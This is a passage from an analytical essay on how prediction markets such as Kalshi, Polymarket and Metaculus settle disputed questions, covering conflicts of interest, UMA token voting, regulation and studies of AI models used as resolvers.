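Much more money depends on the rulings at Kalshi, which writes and settles its own contracts. Kalshi's earnings don't usually depend on which side wins, because traders put up the full amount they could lose, the losing side's money goes to the winning side, and the company collects fees from both.

Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook makes an exception to that neutrality by letting an affiliated firm trade on the exchange for profit. The affiliate and the exchange belong to the same holding company, and at least one Kalshi employee sits on the boards of all three. Kalshi must keep the affiliate's staff, servers and premises separate and deny it access to non-public information about trading and settlement. These barriers make it harder for the affiliate to learn of a ruling early, but the group's owners can still profit from a position that Kalshi settles.

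Kalshi's recusal rule requires members of its board and committees to disclose their interest in a matter and bars them from discussing or voting on it. This includes the Outcome Review Committee, which has 24 hours to decide any case Kalshi refers to it. The rule doesn't mention the markets team, which handles ordinary settlements, though a separate rule forbids employees to trade on confidential information from their work.

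In January 2026, Kalshi listed a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with contracts for different deadlines. Under the terms reproduced in *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death, rather than paying YES in full. If Kalshi considered that price unfair, the Outcome Review Committee would set another.

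American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. Trading continued as reports of his death spread, until Kalshi paused the market. The company then applied the death clause and refunded fees. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives the settlement price as 39.5 per cent. At that price, a trader with 300 YES shares received $118.50 instead of $300, and a trader with 300 NO shares received $181.50 instead of nothing. Most of the difference went to NO holders, and Kalshi did not keep the YES holders' winnings, although some of the angry reactions implied that it had.

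Traders objected that they had correctly predicted Khamenei's exit and that Kalshi had promoted the market heavily on social media for days, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Two class actions followed in March. The *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026) argues that Khamenei had left office by any reasonable reading, so YES should have paid in full. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) extends the dispute to the contract with a 1 April deadline. *Prediction market Kalshi sued over Khamenei trade carveout* (2026) reports a further allegation that Kalshi omitted the clause from the rules summary it showed users and later admitted that earlier disclosures were "grammatically ambiguous". No court appears to have decided either case.

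Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, apologised to users the next morning, according to DL News, but defended the settlement. He said the company doesn't list markets tied directly to death and designs its rules so that nobody profits from a death. After the first lawsuit, he added that Kalshi had followed those rules, under which a death clearly wouldn't resolve the market to YES.

Mansour is right about the main point, because the clause covered exactly what happened and Kalshi wrote it before anyone knew that Khamenei would die. Polymarket's note on the Strategy sale, by contrast, appeared after the decisive news. The traders have a better case about how Kalshi presented the market. Like its student-debt market, this one had a headline that suggested a simpler question than the terms did. A simple headline attracts trades, and Kalshi earns fees on them, so the company had a financial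 interest in the wording well before settlement.

Kalshi had more discretion over the price than over the outcome. The terms specified the last price before the death. WYSU describes the price Kalshi used as the last one before the death was confirmed, while The Defiant describes it as the price when the market closed. Those could be three different moments, and traders who had seen the reports would have been buying YES between them, so a later cut-off would have favoured YES holders. Kalshi chose the moment as well as applying the clause, and an outside judge would have been most useful for that choice.

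Kalshi had a legal stake in the result. A full YES would have paid traders for an assassination, and Kalshi told them that it was avoiding a breach of American rules against such markets. That was a good reason to write the clause, but it also made it hard for Kalshi to give a different answer when applying it. Kalshi added the same treatment to its general rulebook in its March amendment, filed two days after the strikes. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* reports that this treatment applies to any contract mainly about a living person.

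### What the regulator can correct

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American derivatives markets, including Kalshi. Kalshi itself certifies that its new rules comply with the law, and the CFTC can suspend a rule while reviewing it. In an emergency, Kalshi can change a rule and notify the CFTC within 24 hours if advance notice isn't practicable. It used this procedure in October 2025 to amend election contracts it had already certified (Kalshi, *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts*, 2025).

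The regulator has considerable power when it chooses to use it. In June 2026 a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in the state, and later told it to cancel and refund certain trades residents had already made. Kalshi proposed to sell those positions at the market price and cover any losses itself. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the plan and directed Kalshi to honour the trades. The commission reasoned that if courts could undo completed trades, traders would have to price in that risk, making prices less informative. The risk of a bad ruling affects prices in the same way, and Manifold's traders had to price it in before the AI extinction statement appeared.

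But that order protected trades from cancellation. It didn't address whether Kalshi had recorded a correct outcome, and it gives a trader who disputes a settlement no right to a hearing. The extent of federal authority is also disputed. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports that in August 2026 an appeals court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading sports contracts on Kalshi is gambling.

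### What independent rulings cost

Having staff resolve questions instead of the people who wrote them takes time, which limits how many questions a platform can accept. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 questions with AI assistance, each took 13 minutes on average, and the slowest took 55. Metaculus's 15-minute limit probably leads it to reject some important questions that are slow to check. Manifold's users had created 130,000 markets when Grugett defended its record. At 13 minutes each, resolving them would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. Manifold couldn't provide that much staff time for a play-money site, but it could assign outside judges only to markets whose creators hold a position and whose outcome somebody disputes.

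Having staff resolve questions is also slower. Ruth can open a market on Manifold at once and resolve it within minutes of the county's notice. On Metaculus she might wait two weeks for approval and then wait again for an administrator to resolve the question, which is too long if the question is about next weekend. Staff resolution is least suited to personal questions, since only the author can answer them.

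Despite these drawbacks, having an administrator resolve public questions is valuable because an administrator who hasn't forecast on the question, unlike a creator with a position, has no reason to lean one way on a close call. Any remaining bias is likely to come from the platform's interests, which are weaker on a single question but apply to thousands.

One such interest is Metaculus's published accuracy, which depends on its own administrators' rulings and leaves out every question they annul. Suppose the site annuls 8 questions in every 100, and the community scores 0.108 on the other 92, its figure for 2021. If the community would have scored 0.25 on the missing 8, its true average would be

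(92 × 0.108 + 8 × 0.25) / 100 ≈ 0.119

That difference is about ten times the gap between the plain community median and Metaculus's weighted model in the same year. Nothing suggests that administrators annul questions to protect the average, and the community might have done just as well on the annulled ones. Outsiders could check this by resolving a sample of those questions without seeing the forecasts. If many had clear answers and the community had mostly been wrong about them, Metaculus would have a bias that none of its rules on authors could prevent.

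## Polymarket disputes decided by voters who may hold bets

Metaculus and Kalshi settle disputed questions themselves, but on Polymarket's international site, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on them. Many of these voters also bet on Polymarket. The company adopted this system in 2022. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that handing disputes to outsiders strengthened the company's argument that it was a decentralised offshore service beyond the CFTC's reach. The voters are anonymous and do not have to disclose their bets.

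### From a proposal to a vote

Suppose Ruth's bridge question were a Polymarket market. One lane is open, the deadline has passed, and someone has proposed NO with the usual $750 bond. A trader who thinks one lane is enough for YES has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a matching bond.

Under the bond rules Polymarket published in May 2026, the winner of a dispute gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's. A challenger therefore risks $750 to gain $375. If *p* is the chance of winning, a challenger with no shares in the market breaks even when 375*p* = 750(1 − *p*), or when *p* is two-thirds. But someone with 5,000 YES shares, which would be worthless if the market resolved NO, stands to gain $5,375 and breaks even at about 12 per cent. Traders with positions therefore have the most reason to challenge, and they have as strong an incentive to try a weak argument as to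 catch a mistake.

The first challenge starts a new round, in which somebody proposes an answer again. According to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the software that links UMA to Polymarket, token holders still vote on the challenged round, but the result doesn't bind the market. If nobody challenges the second proposal within two hours, it becomes the outcome. Otherwise, the token holders decide.

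Both sides then have a day or two to post evidence and argue on UMA's Discord server, and voting takes about two more days. In the blockchain records that Nechepurenko studied, the median time from a second-round challenge to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

Each voter's weight depends on how many UMA tokens they have staked, or deposited for voting. Voters submit sealed choices and reveal them later, so nobody can copy the votes already cast. According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's guide to the voting system, a result is valid only if voters use at least 5 million tokens and 65 per cent of all staked tokens back one answer. Otherwise, the vote runs again.

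### Why voters follow the expected majority

The system relies on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting one another because each expects the others to choose it. In an easy case, such as when the bridge is plainly shut, that answer is the truth, because every voter expects the others to report it.

UMA enforces this with financial penalties and rewards. When the current system launched in 2023, voters lost 0.1 per cent of their stake each time they missed a vote or voted with the minority, and the penalties went to those who had voted with the majority. The software can't check what happened on the bridge, so it treats any vote that differs from the winning answer as wrong.

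Suppose a voter is sure that one lane counts but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that NO will win. Voting YES carries an expected penalty of 0.07 per cent of her stake, and voting NO one of 0.03 per cent. If she cares only about her tokens, she should vote NO. Her own reading of the rules then matters only as a clue to how others will read them, and a recommendation from Polymarket or a large token holder is often a better clue. Sealed ballots don't prevent voting this way, because voters can announce their intentions on Discord.

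The penalty also does little to restrain a voter with a large bet. Let *V* be the value of her stake, *m* the chance that the majority will go against her bet, *D* what she gains if her side wins, and *π* the chance that her vote decides the result. Leaving aside the share of other people's penalties that she might receive, she does better by voting for her bet when

*πD* > 0.001*V*(2*m* − 1)

A voter with $100,000 of tokens and a 90 per cent chance of ending up in the minority has an expected loss of $80 from voting YES. If she owns 5,000 YES shares, a 1.6 per cent chance of deciding the vote is enough to make voting YES worthwhile. Small token holders rarely have that chance, so the penalty deters them from voting for their own bets more effectively than it deters large holders.

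### Who may propose an outcome

Most disputed markets must go through two proposals before the vote is binding, and since September 2025 Polymarket has restricted who can make those proposals. The change began with *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), which UMA's token holders approved in August 2025. It gave Polymarket its own version of the oracle to manage, with control over the bond size, the length of the challenge period and the list of permitted proposers. Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, must both agree to any change to the software.

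The initial whitelist had 37 addresses. According to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), they belonged to employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 per cent accuracy. Risk Labs then lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months, and the list grew to 156 addresses in October and 177 in November.

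The proposer whitelist applies only to markets that Polymarket selects, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, part of an independent handbook for traders, says that most markets now use it. As of November 2026, Polymarket's documentation still says that "anyone can propose a resolution", but this is true only of the remaining markets, where newcomers can build the record they need to join the list. Anyone can still dispute a proposed outcome in any market. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* adds that Risk Labs can change the list at its discretion.

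UMA reported that in the first month wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent, compared with August. Those falls could reflect a change in the kinds of markets that closed that month. But the list could plausibly have caused them, because it mainly shut out beginners. According to PolymarketGuide, a Risk Labs employee said that the addresses on the list had already made 96 per cent of proposals in the preceding three months. If nothing else changed, the other 4 per cent of proposals had caused about two-thirds of the disputes.

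Including Polymarket's own staff on the list is harder to defend. PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist Address Standards* argues that an employee's proposed outcome works like a clarification that the criteria have been met. Polymarket is unlikely to issue a later note against its own employee's proposal, so a challenger has to argue against the company as well as the answer. Outsiders can't tell when an employee has made a proposal because, as PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* points out, there is no public record of who owns the addresses.

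A few addresses make most of the proposals. Nechepurenko counted 13,707 proposals on the managed version of the oracle in September 2025, and a single address made 66 per cent of them. In November the busiest address made 45 per cent of 27,378 proposals, and the top five made 71 per cent. One person may own several addresses, so the actual concentration could be higher.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the busy addresses probably belong to bots that report sports results. In the settled cases Nechepurenko could check, the first proposal matched the final answer more than 99.7 per cent of the time in each of those months. An unchallenged proposal becomes the final answer, so the match doesn't prove the answers were right, but it is consistent with mostly routine results. He counted 87 addresses that made proposals in September, more than twice the number on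 the initial list. Some may have proposed before enforcement began on 5 September, and others may have done so in managed markets where Polymarket hadn't applied the list.

### How often disputes happen

Up to the end of November 2025, Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 per cent. Far fewer markets reach a binding vote, because most disputes end when somebody makes a second proposal that nobody challenges. Only 253 of the disputes were challenges to a second proposal, which can lead to a binding vote. That is about 0.16 per cent of the roughly 156,000 questions that had settled by then.

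The number of disputes has grown since then. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 markets had triggered disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. The number of markets has also grown, so this doesn't show that a given market is more likely to be disputed.

A low rate across all markets is weak evidence about the contested ones, which attract a great deal of trading. Briefs (2026), summarising an analysis by Bloomberg, reports 230 contested contracts in April 2026 with a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands, so this figure isn't the amount that depended on the rulings. Ten trades of one 50-cent share add $5 to the volume, but the ruling decides only who receives $1. Measuring the money at stake requires the number of shares outstanding when the dispute began, which press reports seldom give.

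### Voters with positions

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* used blockchain records to find out how many voters had bets on the questions they were deciding. Chepkova reports that the newspaper linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.

Briefs puts the *Journal's* count at more than 300 disputes with a conflicted voter. If that is one in five, the pool was about 1,500 disputes. The count is very sensitive to how many voters bet, because it includes any dispute with at least one such voter. With 100 independent voters, a dispute has a 20 per cent chance of including someone with a stake if about one voter in 450 holds a position, and a 63 per cent chance if one in 100 does. A set of disputes weighted towards large, popular markets could therefore show a much higher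 rate.

The *Journal* counted only direct links between accounts, so it would have found more conflicts with a looser standard. Its method also misses voters who bet through unconnected accounts, which makes one in five a minimum for the disputes it examined. The figure doesn't measure how much of the voting power belonged to people with a stake, or how large their bets were, because one voter with ten tokens and a $20 bet is enough for a dispute to count as conflicted.

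Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the UMA tokens voted on Polymarket resolutions over three years. These wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position", according to the Bloomberg passage quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The *Journal* similarly found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

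The nine wallets were always on the winning side, which is unsurprising because a bloc with half the votes wins almost any majority contest in which it stays united. Their unity is more interesting, but it could mean that they have one owner, or that their owners coordinate, all read the rules carefully, or all follow Polymarket's guidance. If the nine wallets also hold half of the staked tokens, the 65 per cent rule lets them block any answer alone, but they need the votes of 30 per cent of the other tokens to impose one.

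### Whether the bets decide the votes

Even if voters with a stake always sided with their own bets, this would not show that they voted dishonestly. As with Manifold creators, a voter's reading of the rules could explain both her bet and her vote.

A voter may also have bet because of how she expected the vote to go. Large token holders know their own plans before others do, and members of a bloc that always votes together have a good idea of the result. They can use this knowledge to profit at the expense of traders who lack it, without casting a false vote. The trading can therefore be unfair even when the outcome is correct, as it can when a question author trades knowing how she will clarify her own question.

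Some voters openly defend voting on markets in which they hold positions. UMA.rocks, a service to which token holders could delegate their votes, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and told the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

He has a point, since traders have often studied a market's rules more closely than anyone else. But they can share what they know without voting, by presenting evidence in the debate period, which exists for that purpose. Courts similarly hear from the parties to a case, who usually know the most about it, but don't let them sit on the jury.

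DL News reported more serious allegations of coordination, including a token holder's claim that bettors asked for votes matching their bets. Two traders accused by its sources denied coordinating, and one called the idea an "urban legend". Polymarket's terms prohibit manipulation but, according to DL News, don't define it.

Defenders of the system could reply that the conflicted votes changed no outcome. In one sense this is probably true, but the test is too easy to pass. Let *y* be the winning side's share of the vote, and *c* the share that belonged to voters with a stake in that side. Removing their votes changes the winner only if *y* − *c* is smaller than 1 − *y*, or

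*c* > 2*y* − 1

If the winning side has 95 per cent of the votes, conflicted voters would need more than 90 per cent of all votes to have changed the result. Even in a full vote won with the minimum of 65 per cent, they would need more than 30 per cent. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so most voters try to join the majority, and lopsided results are to be expected whether or not the outcome was right.

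Subtracting conflicted voters' votes also ignores their influence on other people. In the market on whether Trump had spoken to Xi, the price jumped after a voter with about a tenth of the vote announced support for YES. A bettor with a large share of the vote could persuade many disinterested voters to follow, and their votes would still count as independent after the bettor's own were removed. The defence would need to hold for the votes people would have cast if the conflicted voters had kept quiet, which a blockchain doesn't record.

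Better data could still separate belief from self-interest. Researchers would need to know each voter's position, when they acquired it, and how they voted. The most useful voters would be those who bought their shares before the ambiguity arose. Anyone who bought YES in May, when most people expected the bridge to open fully or not at all, wasn't betting on whether a single open lane would count. If early YES holders later voted YES more often than early NO holders, with voters who held no shares somewhere in between, that would be good evidence that the bets affected the votes.

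Researchers would also want to know how often conflicted voters ended up in the minority. Voters who backed their bets despite a penalty either held a sincere belief or had more to gain from the shares, and the size of the bet would help to distinguish the two. Voters who were almost never in the minority had probably bought the side they already expected to win. Finally, researchers would need blind readings by disinterested people, as in the test suggested for Manifold creators.

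The trades and votes are public, but wallet ownership is not, and a voter can hold voting tokens in one wallet and market shares in another. Even so, a study of only the accounts that journalists have linked would be more informative than another count of disputes with at least one conflicted voter.

### The Ukraine minerals market

The best-known accusation of an attack on UMA's voting concerns Polymarket's market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Ukraine had accepted the terms of a draft in late February, but the signing collapsed after Zelensky and Trump quarrelled at the White House. Talks were continuing when the market resolved YES several days before the deadline. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April.

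The argument for YES is that the question was about agreeing to a deal, not signing one. Ukraine had agreed to a text in February, and its leaders still said they wanted a deal. If the market was about political willingness, that could reasonably count as agreement.

On the other reading, there was no deal to agree to until both governments had settled on one. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* treated the market as being about a signed deal, and nobody had signed anything. This is the better reading, because an acceptance in February meant little once the signing had failed and the terms were open again. Voters could also have answered that it was too early to tell, rather than YES or NO, because there were still days left.

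Suspicion fell on BornTooLate.eth, a token holder who voted YES and was one of the five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million UMA tokens. CoinDesk reported that Polymarket users were angry about a vote they considered factually incorrect, while UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended.

One voter is unlikely to have imposed the result alone. A valid vote needs at least 5 million tokens, so 1.3 million could have been no more than 26 per cent of those cast. The final tally was 99 per cent for YES, so most of the winning votes came from other tokens. Some of their owners may have believed YES was correct, while others may have seen which way the vote was heading and wanted to avoid a penalty, especially as Polymarket's recommendation of NO came too late to change anyone's mind.

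CoinDesk also found that nobody appeared to have made much money. This weakens the theory that someone bought votes to rescue a large bet, although profits in unlinked accounts wouldn't show up. The headline figure of $7 million doesn't help establish a motive either, because it appears to be the market's trading volume. The case is better evidence that voters can converge on a poor answer than that a bettor paid for one. When a system penalises disagreement, this can happen even if no voter has a bet on the outcome.

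Voters have also gone against Polymarket's view of the facts, so their deference to it had limits, at least in 2024. That year, nearly all of them decided that Donald Trump's son Barron was probably not involved in launching a cryptocurrency called DJT, while Polymarket called the evidence that he was involved "conclusive". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the voters had acted honestly and had chosen "the least bad answer in a difficult situation".

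### Zelensky's suit

A few months after the minerals vote, traders were arguing over a market on whether Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He had worn military-style outfits in public since Russia's full-scale invasion, but in late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. A consensus of credible reporting was to decide the outcome.

The case for YES began with the ordinary meaning of "suit", a jacket and trousers made to be worn together. Several news outlets had called his outfit a suit, and under the rule, voters had to rely on reporting instead of their own knowledge of tailoring. *Call for Slashing*, a complaint posted on UMA's forum during the dispute, argued that dated, credible evidence proved he had worn a suit within the period.

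Supporters of NO replied that the jacket had a military cut, that he wore no tie, and that the outfit was a smarter version of his usual wartime dress. News reports disagreed about what to call it, so there was no consensus. Polymarket said in a note that credible reporting hadn't confirmed a suit, and the market resolved NO.

Both readings were defensible. YES had the stronger argument about the word, but a rule requiring consensus favours NO whenever reporters disagree. A disinterested panel might well have split, so this market is poor evidence of bias, however much anyone had bet. The $237 million figure that The Defiant gives for the market is its trading volume, so less than that changed hands because of the ruling.

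The person who posted the forum complaint was angry that many voters had chosen "too early" after the deadline had passed, and wanted UMA to penalise them for bad faith. But "too early" could have been a sensible answer if those voters were judging a proposal made before the deadline. UMA's automatic penalty also doesn't depend on whether a vote was sensible or made in good faith. If "too early" had won, the penalty would have fallen on the people who voted YES, including any who had carefully read the rules and the news.

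### Reforms up to December 2026

By the time of the *Journal's* investigation, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, was calling the dispute process "messy" and promising improvements. A lawsuit that followed in July alleged that the process was open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026). Polymarket has since changed parts of the system, but UMA's token holders still vote on disputed markets, according to its resolution page as of November 2026. The page includes no rule against voting on a market in which the voter holds a position.

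Polymarket no longer needs voters to settle markets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall over a set period. It takes average prices at the start and end of the period from Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, and compares them automatically. A trader could still try to move the price itself. The method works because the question is purely numerical, so it can't settle markets like those on the suit and the minerals deal.

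Polymarket has also been moving to a second version of its software, with a new link to UMA. OpenZeppelin reviewed that link in July 2026 and described how a Polymarket administrator or an arbitrator can record a result directly, for instance when a market gets stuck. A month earlier, during the Strategy dispute, The Defiant had reported that Polymarket couldn't override a vote. Administrators could already settle a market by hand under certain conditions in the older software, but they seem to have intervened very rarely. Among 185,550 questions, Nechepurenko found 17 events in which someone paused or flagged a market and ten other administrative events. If Polymarket recorded results directly in contested markets, the company would decide them instead of anonymous bettors, as Kalshi does with its own markets.

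Polymarket's own planned token may bring a more radical change. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* reports that the token is expected to play a part in disputes and might replace UMA's voting. Whether that would help depends on who held the token. If Polymarket gave it to active traders, for example, an even larger share of the voters would hold bets.

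Lower rewards for UMA voters could also leave more of the voting to people with bets. *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a proposal on UMA's forum, would cut those rewards from 0.130 to 0.095 tokens a second, or from about 4.1 million to 3 million a year. One voter replied that voting was already time-consuming and that the penalty for missing a vote was far too high compared with the reward. A cut would give token holders without bets less reason to keep voting, while people with bets would still want to vote to protect their positions.

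The obvious reform is to bar people from voting on markets in which they hold shares. UMA could enforce this against wallets visibly linked to a Polymarket account, which by the *Journal's* count would cover at least 60 per cent of active voters. Determined voters would move their bets to a new account, so the rule would work fully only if voters had to prove their identity. An easier measure would be to publish each linked voter's position beside their vote once voting closes. It would also miss hidden accounts, but anyone could check how large the visible stakes were, and the people who defend voting with a position would have no reason to object.

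## AI models as resolvers

An AI model that resolved Ruth's bridge question would own no shares in the answer, unlike many of UMA's voters. It would also be quick and cheap. UMA has built a bot that resolves questions for about half a cent each, according to Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). But somebody has to choose the model, run it and decide what to do when it is wrong, and that person may have a stake in the answer.

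### From criteria to ruling

The operator gives the model Ruth's headline, criteria and deadline. The model searches the web, or reads results that a separate search program has collected, and finds the county's notice titled "Partial reopening". The model then returns an outcome, a written explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the single lane, it might return YES with a confidence of 0.6.

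Some systems ask several models, or one model several times, and take the majority answer. If the answers differ or confidence is low, the system can pass the question to a person. UMA's bot sends questions about numbers to a program that looks up the data and sends the rest to a model that searches the web. The bot can reply "Too Early" if there isn't enough evidence.

The bot then checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices. This may catch blunders, but it also gives people with money on the question some influence over the answer.

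### Matching Polymarket's outcomes

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether models could replace UMA's voters. They found 558 disputed events on Polymarket in records up to October 2025, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. They had five models search the web and resolve each of the 259 under Polymarket's rules, running every model three times and taking its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the recorded outcome in 232 markets, or 89.58 per cent. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, while GPT-4o matched 78 per cent and a search version of GPT-4o matched 71 per cent.

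A model can match the recorded resolution and still be wrong, because UMA's voters have reason to back whichever answer they expect to win. In the Ukraine minerals market, for example, a model would have been marked correct for answering YES, although nobody had signed a deal.

Suppose 10 per cent of the recorded outcomes were wrong. A model that matched 89.58 per cent of all the recorded outcomes could be right 99.58 per cent of the time, if it disagreed with every wrong outcome, or only 79.58 per cent, if all its disagreements were mistakes. Readers with no stake in the markets could narrow that range by judging the 27 markets where DeepSeek disagreed with the record and a sample of those where it agreed.

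A model could also have matched the record without understanding the rules. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but that information included market prices and any note from Polymarket. UMA voters rarely go against such a note, so a model that copied it would usually have matched their decision.

The date limit was also only an instruction in the prompt, so a search engine could still return later articles, including reports of the ruling itself. A model may also have learned about an older dispute in training. A stricter test would give the models an archive with nothing published after the vote and use only disputes that arose after their training ended.

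The 259 markets may not all have gone to a binding vote. Wen and colleagues included any market with at least one dispute and a final outcome, and most disputes end when a second proposal goes unchallenged. Many of the 259 may therefore have been fairly easy to resolve once somebody had corrected a careless first proposal.

Wen and colleagues don't report how many markets resolved each way, so it is also unclear how well a program that always answered NO would have done. If 70 per cent resolved NO, that program would have scored 70, and the search version of GPT-4o would barely have beaten it. DeepSeek would still have made only about a third as many errors as the program. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing models' forecasts on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with a forecast that ignores what each question asks.

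Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets people would dispute. They gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which were later disputed, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57 per cent, and two models scored below 50. Wen and colleagues concluded that a market's wording has little to do with whether people dispute it.

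That conclusion may be too strong. With so many markets, GPT-4o's score of 40 per cent is very unlikely to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given 60 per cent, better than any of the four models. The rules evidently contain some information about which markets will cause trouble, though not enough to identify them reliably.

### Errors that models share

Kota tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. For each question, all three received the same sources, up to ten, none published more than a day after the market resolved. Individually, the models matched Kalshi's outcomes 81 to 82 per cent of the time. A vote weighted by their confidence matched 83.43 per cent of outcomes. Always answering NO would have matched 59 per cent. Kota treated Kalshi's rulings as correct, so a model that disagreed with Kalshi about a market like the one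 on Khamenei would have counted as wrong.

Accuracy varied by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93 per cent of sports questions, 79 per cent of political ones and 58 per cent of those about companies. Kota also describes an earlier Chainlink test of a single model on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, in which the model scored 99.7 per cent on sports and about 84 per cent on politics.

The vote gained so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. If three models were each right 82 per cent of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a simple majority would be right about 91 per cent of the time:

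0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The actual majority was right 83 per cent of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

Some shared errors came from gaps in the sources. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. All three models answered NO because none of the ten articles mentioned him as a host, but he did host an episode. Another asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99. The sources contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a reported figure as evidence that the index had never risen above that level.

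Other errors came from how the models read their sources. On a question about whether the first budget reconciliation law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. The models still answered NO because no source explicitly said the bill had become law.

In each of these cases, a question that should have resolved YES resolved NO. Kota chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common this error is. But a resolver that treats missing evidence as a NO will tend to favour people who hold NO shares, even though it has no stake in the outcome. Traders who notice this bias can profit by buying NO on obscure questions.

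Kota also ran a version in which the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy was only 76 per cent, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong arguments spreading between models. The figures don't support this, because revisions turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones and 43 wrong answers into correct ones, a net loss of two. Even before the debate, unanimous answers were correct only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the version without debate, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

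Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning, because when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 per cent of the time. Kota proposes accepting an answer automatically only if all three models agree and their average confidence is above the median, which was 0.91. That rule would have settled 563 questions, or 47 per cent, with 97.87 per cent accuracy, and sent the other 626 to people. Kota didn't send them to anyone. It also took the confidence threshold from the same questions used to test the rule, so the rule might do worse on new ones.

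Accepting every unanimous answer would have settled 82 per cent of the questions, but 114 of those answers would have been wrong, more than half of the errors made by majority vote. Models that draw on the same incomplete sources can agree on a wrong answer without any sign to alert the operator.

Passing the hard questions to people can also bring back the conflict of interest the model was supposed to remove. If those people are UMA's voters, their own bets are as much of a problem as before in the markets that need the most judgement. The model would mainly take over questions with obvious answers, on which a conflicted voter had little room to cheat.

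Bosse and colleagues' system resolved its 1,499 AI-written questions in January 2026, using three agents that ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt. When the agents disagreed, on 131 questions, another agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided the answer. It agreed with the Gemini majority, where there was one, 74 per cent of the time. The system resolved 70.6 per cent of the questions as NO and annulled five.

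The expert who resolved a random 100 of these questions found four errors by the system: one false YES, one false NO, and two questions it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent (range 1.6 to 9.8 per cent), which would mean between 24 and 147 wrong outcomes in the full set. This check is better evidence of accuracy than a match with a platform's rulings, because the expert went back to the sources. However, the expert used AI assistance and may have repeated some of the system's mistakes.

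The Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. They tended to rely on snippets from Google without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. They also had trouble establishing that something obscure hadn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required searching the Treasury's database, but the agents used an ordinary web search and got it wrong.

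All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Greater accuracy would not settle the question of who controls the resolver.

### Whoever runs the model

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by the cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto in January 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that AI judges are more neutral than token voters because a model has no financial stake and can't be bribed. Hall suggests recording the exact model and prompt on a blockchain when a market opens, so that traders can inspect them before betting and nobody can change them later. If Ruth had done this, she couldn't have tried several models on the county's notice and used the one whose answer favoured her shares.

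Hall concedes that models make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for a model's known faults as long as the model is predictable. This makes the market fairer to traders, but it is less useful to anyone who reads the price as a forecast of the event alone, because the price also reflects the errors traders expect from the model.

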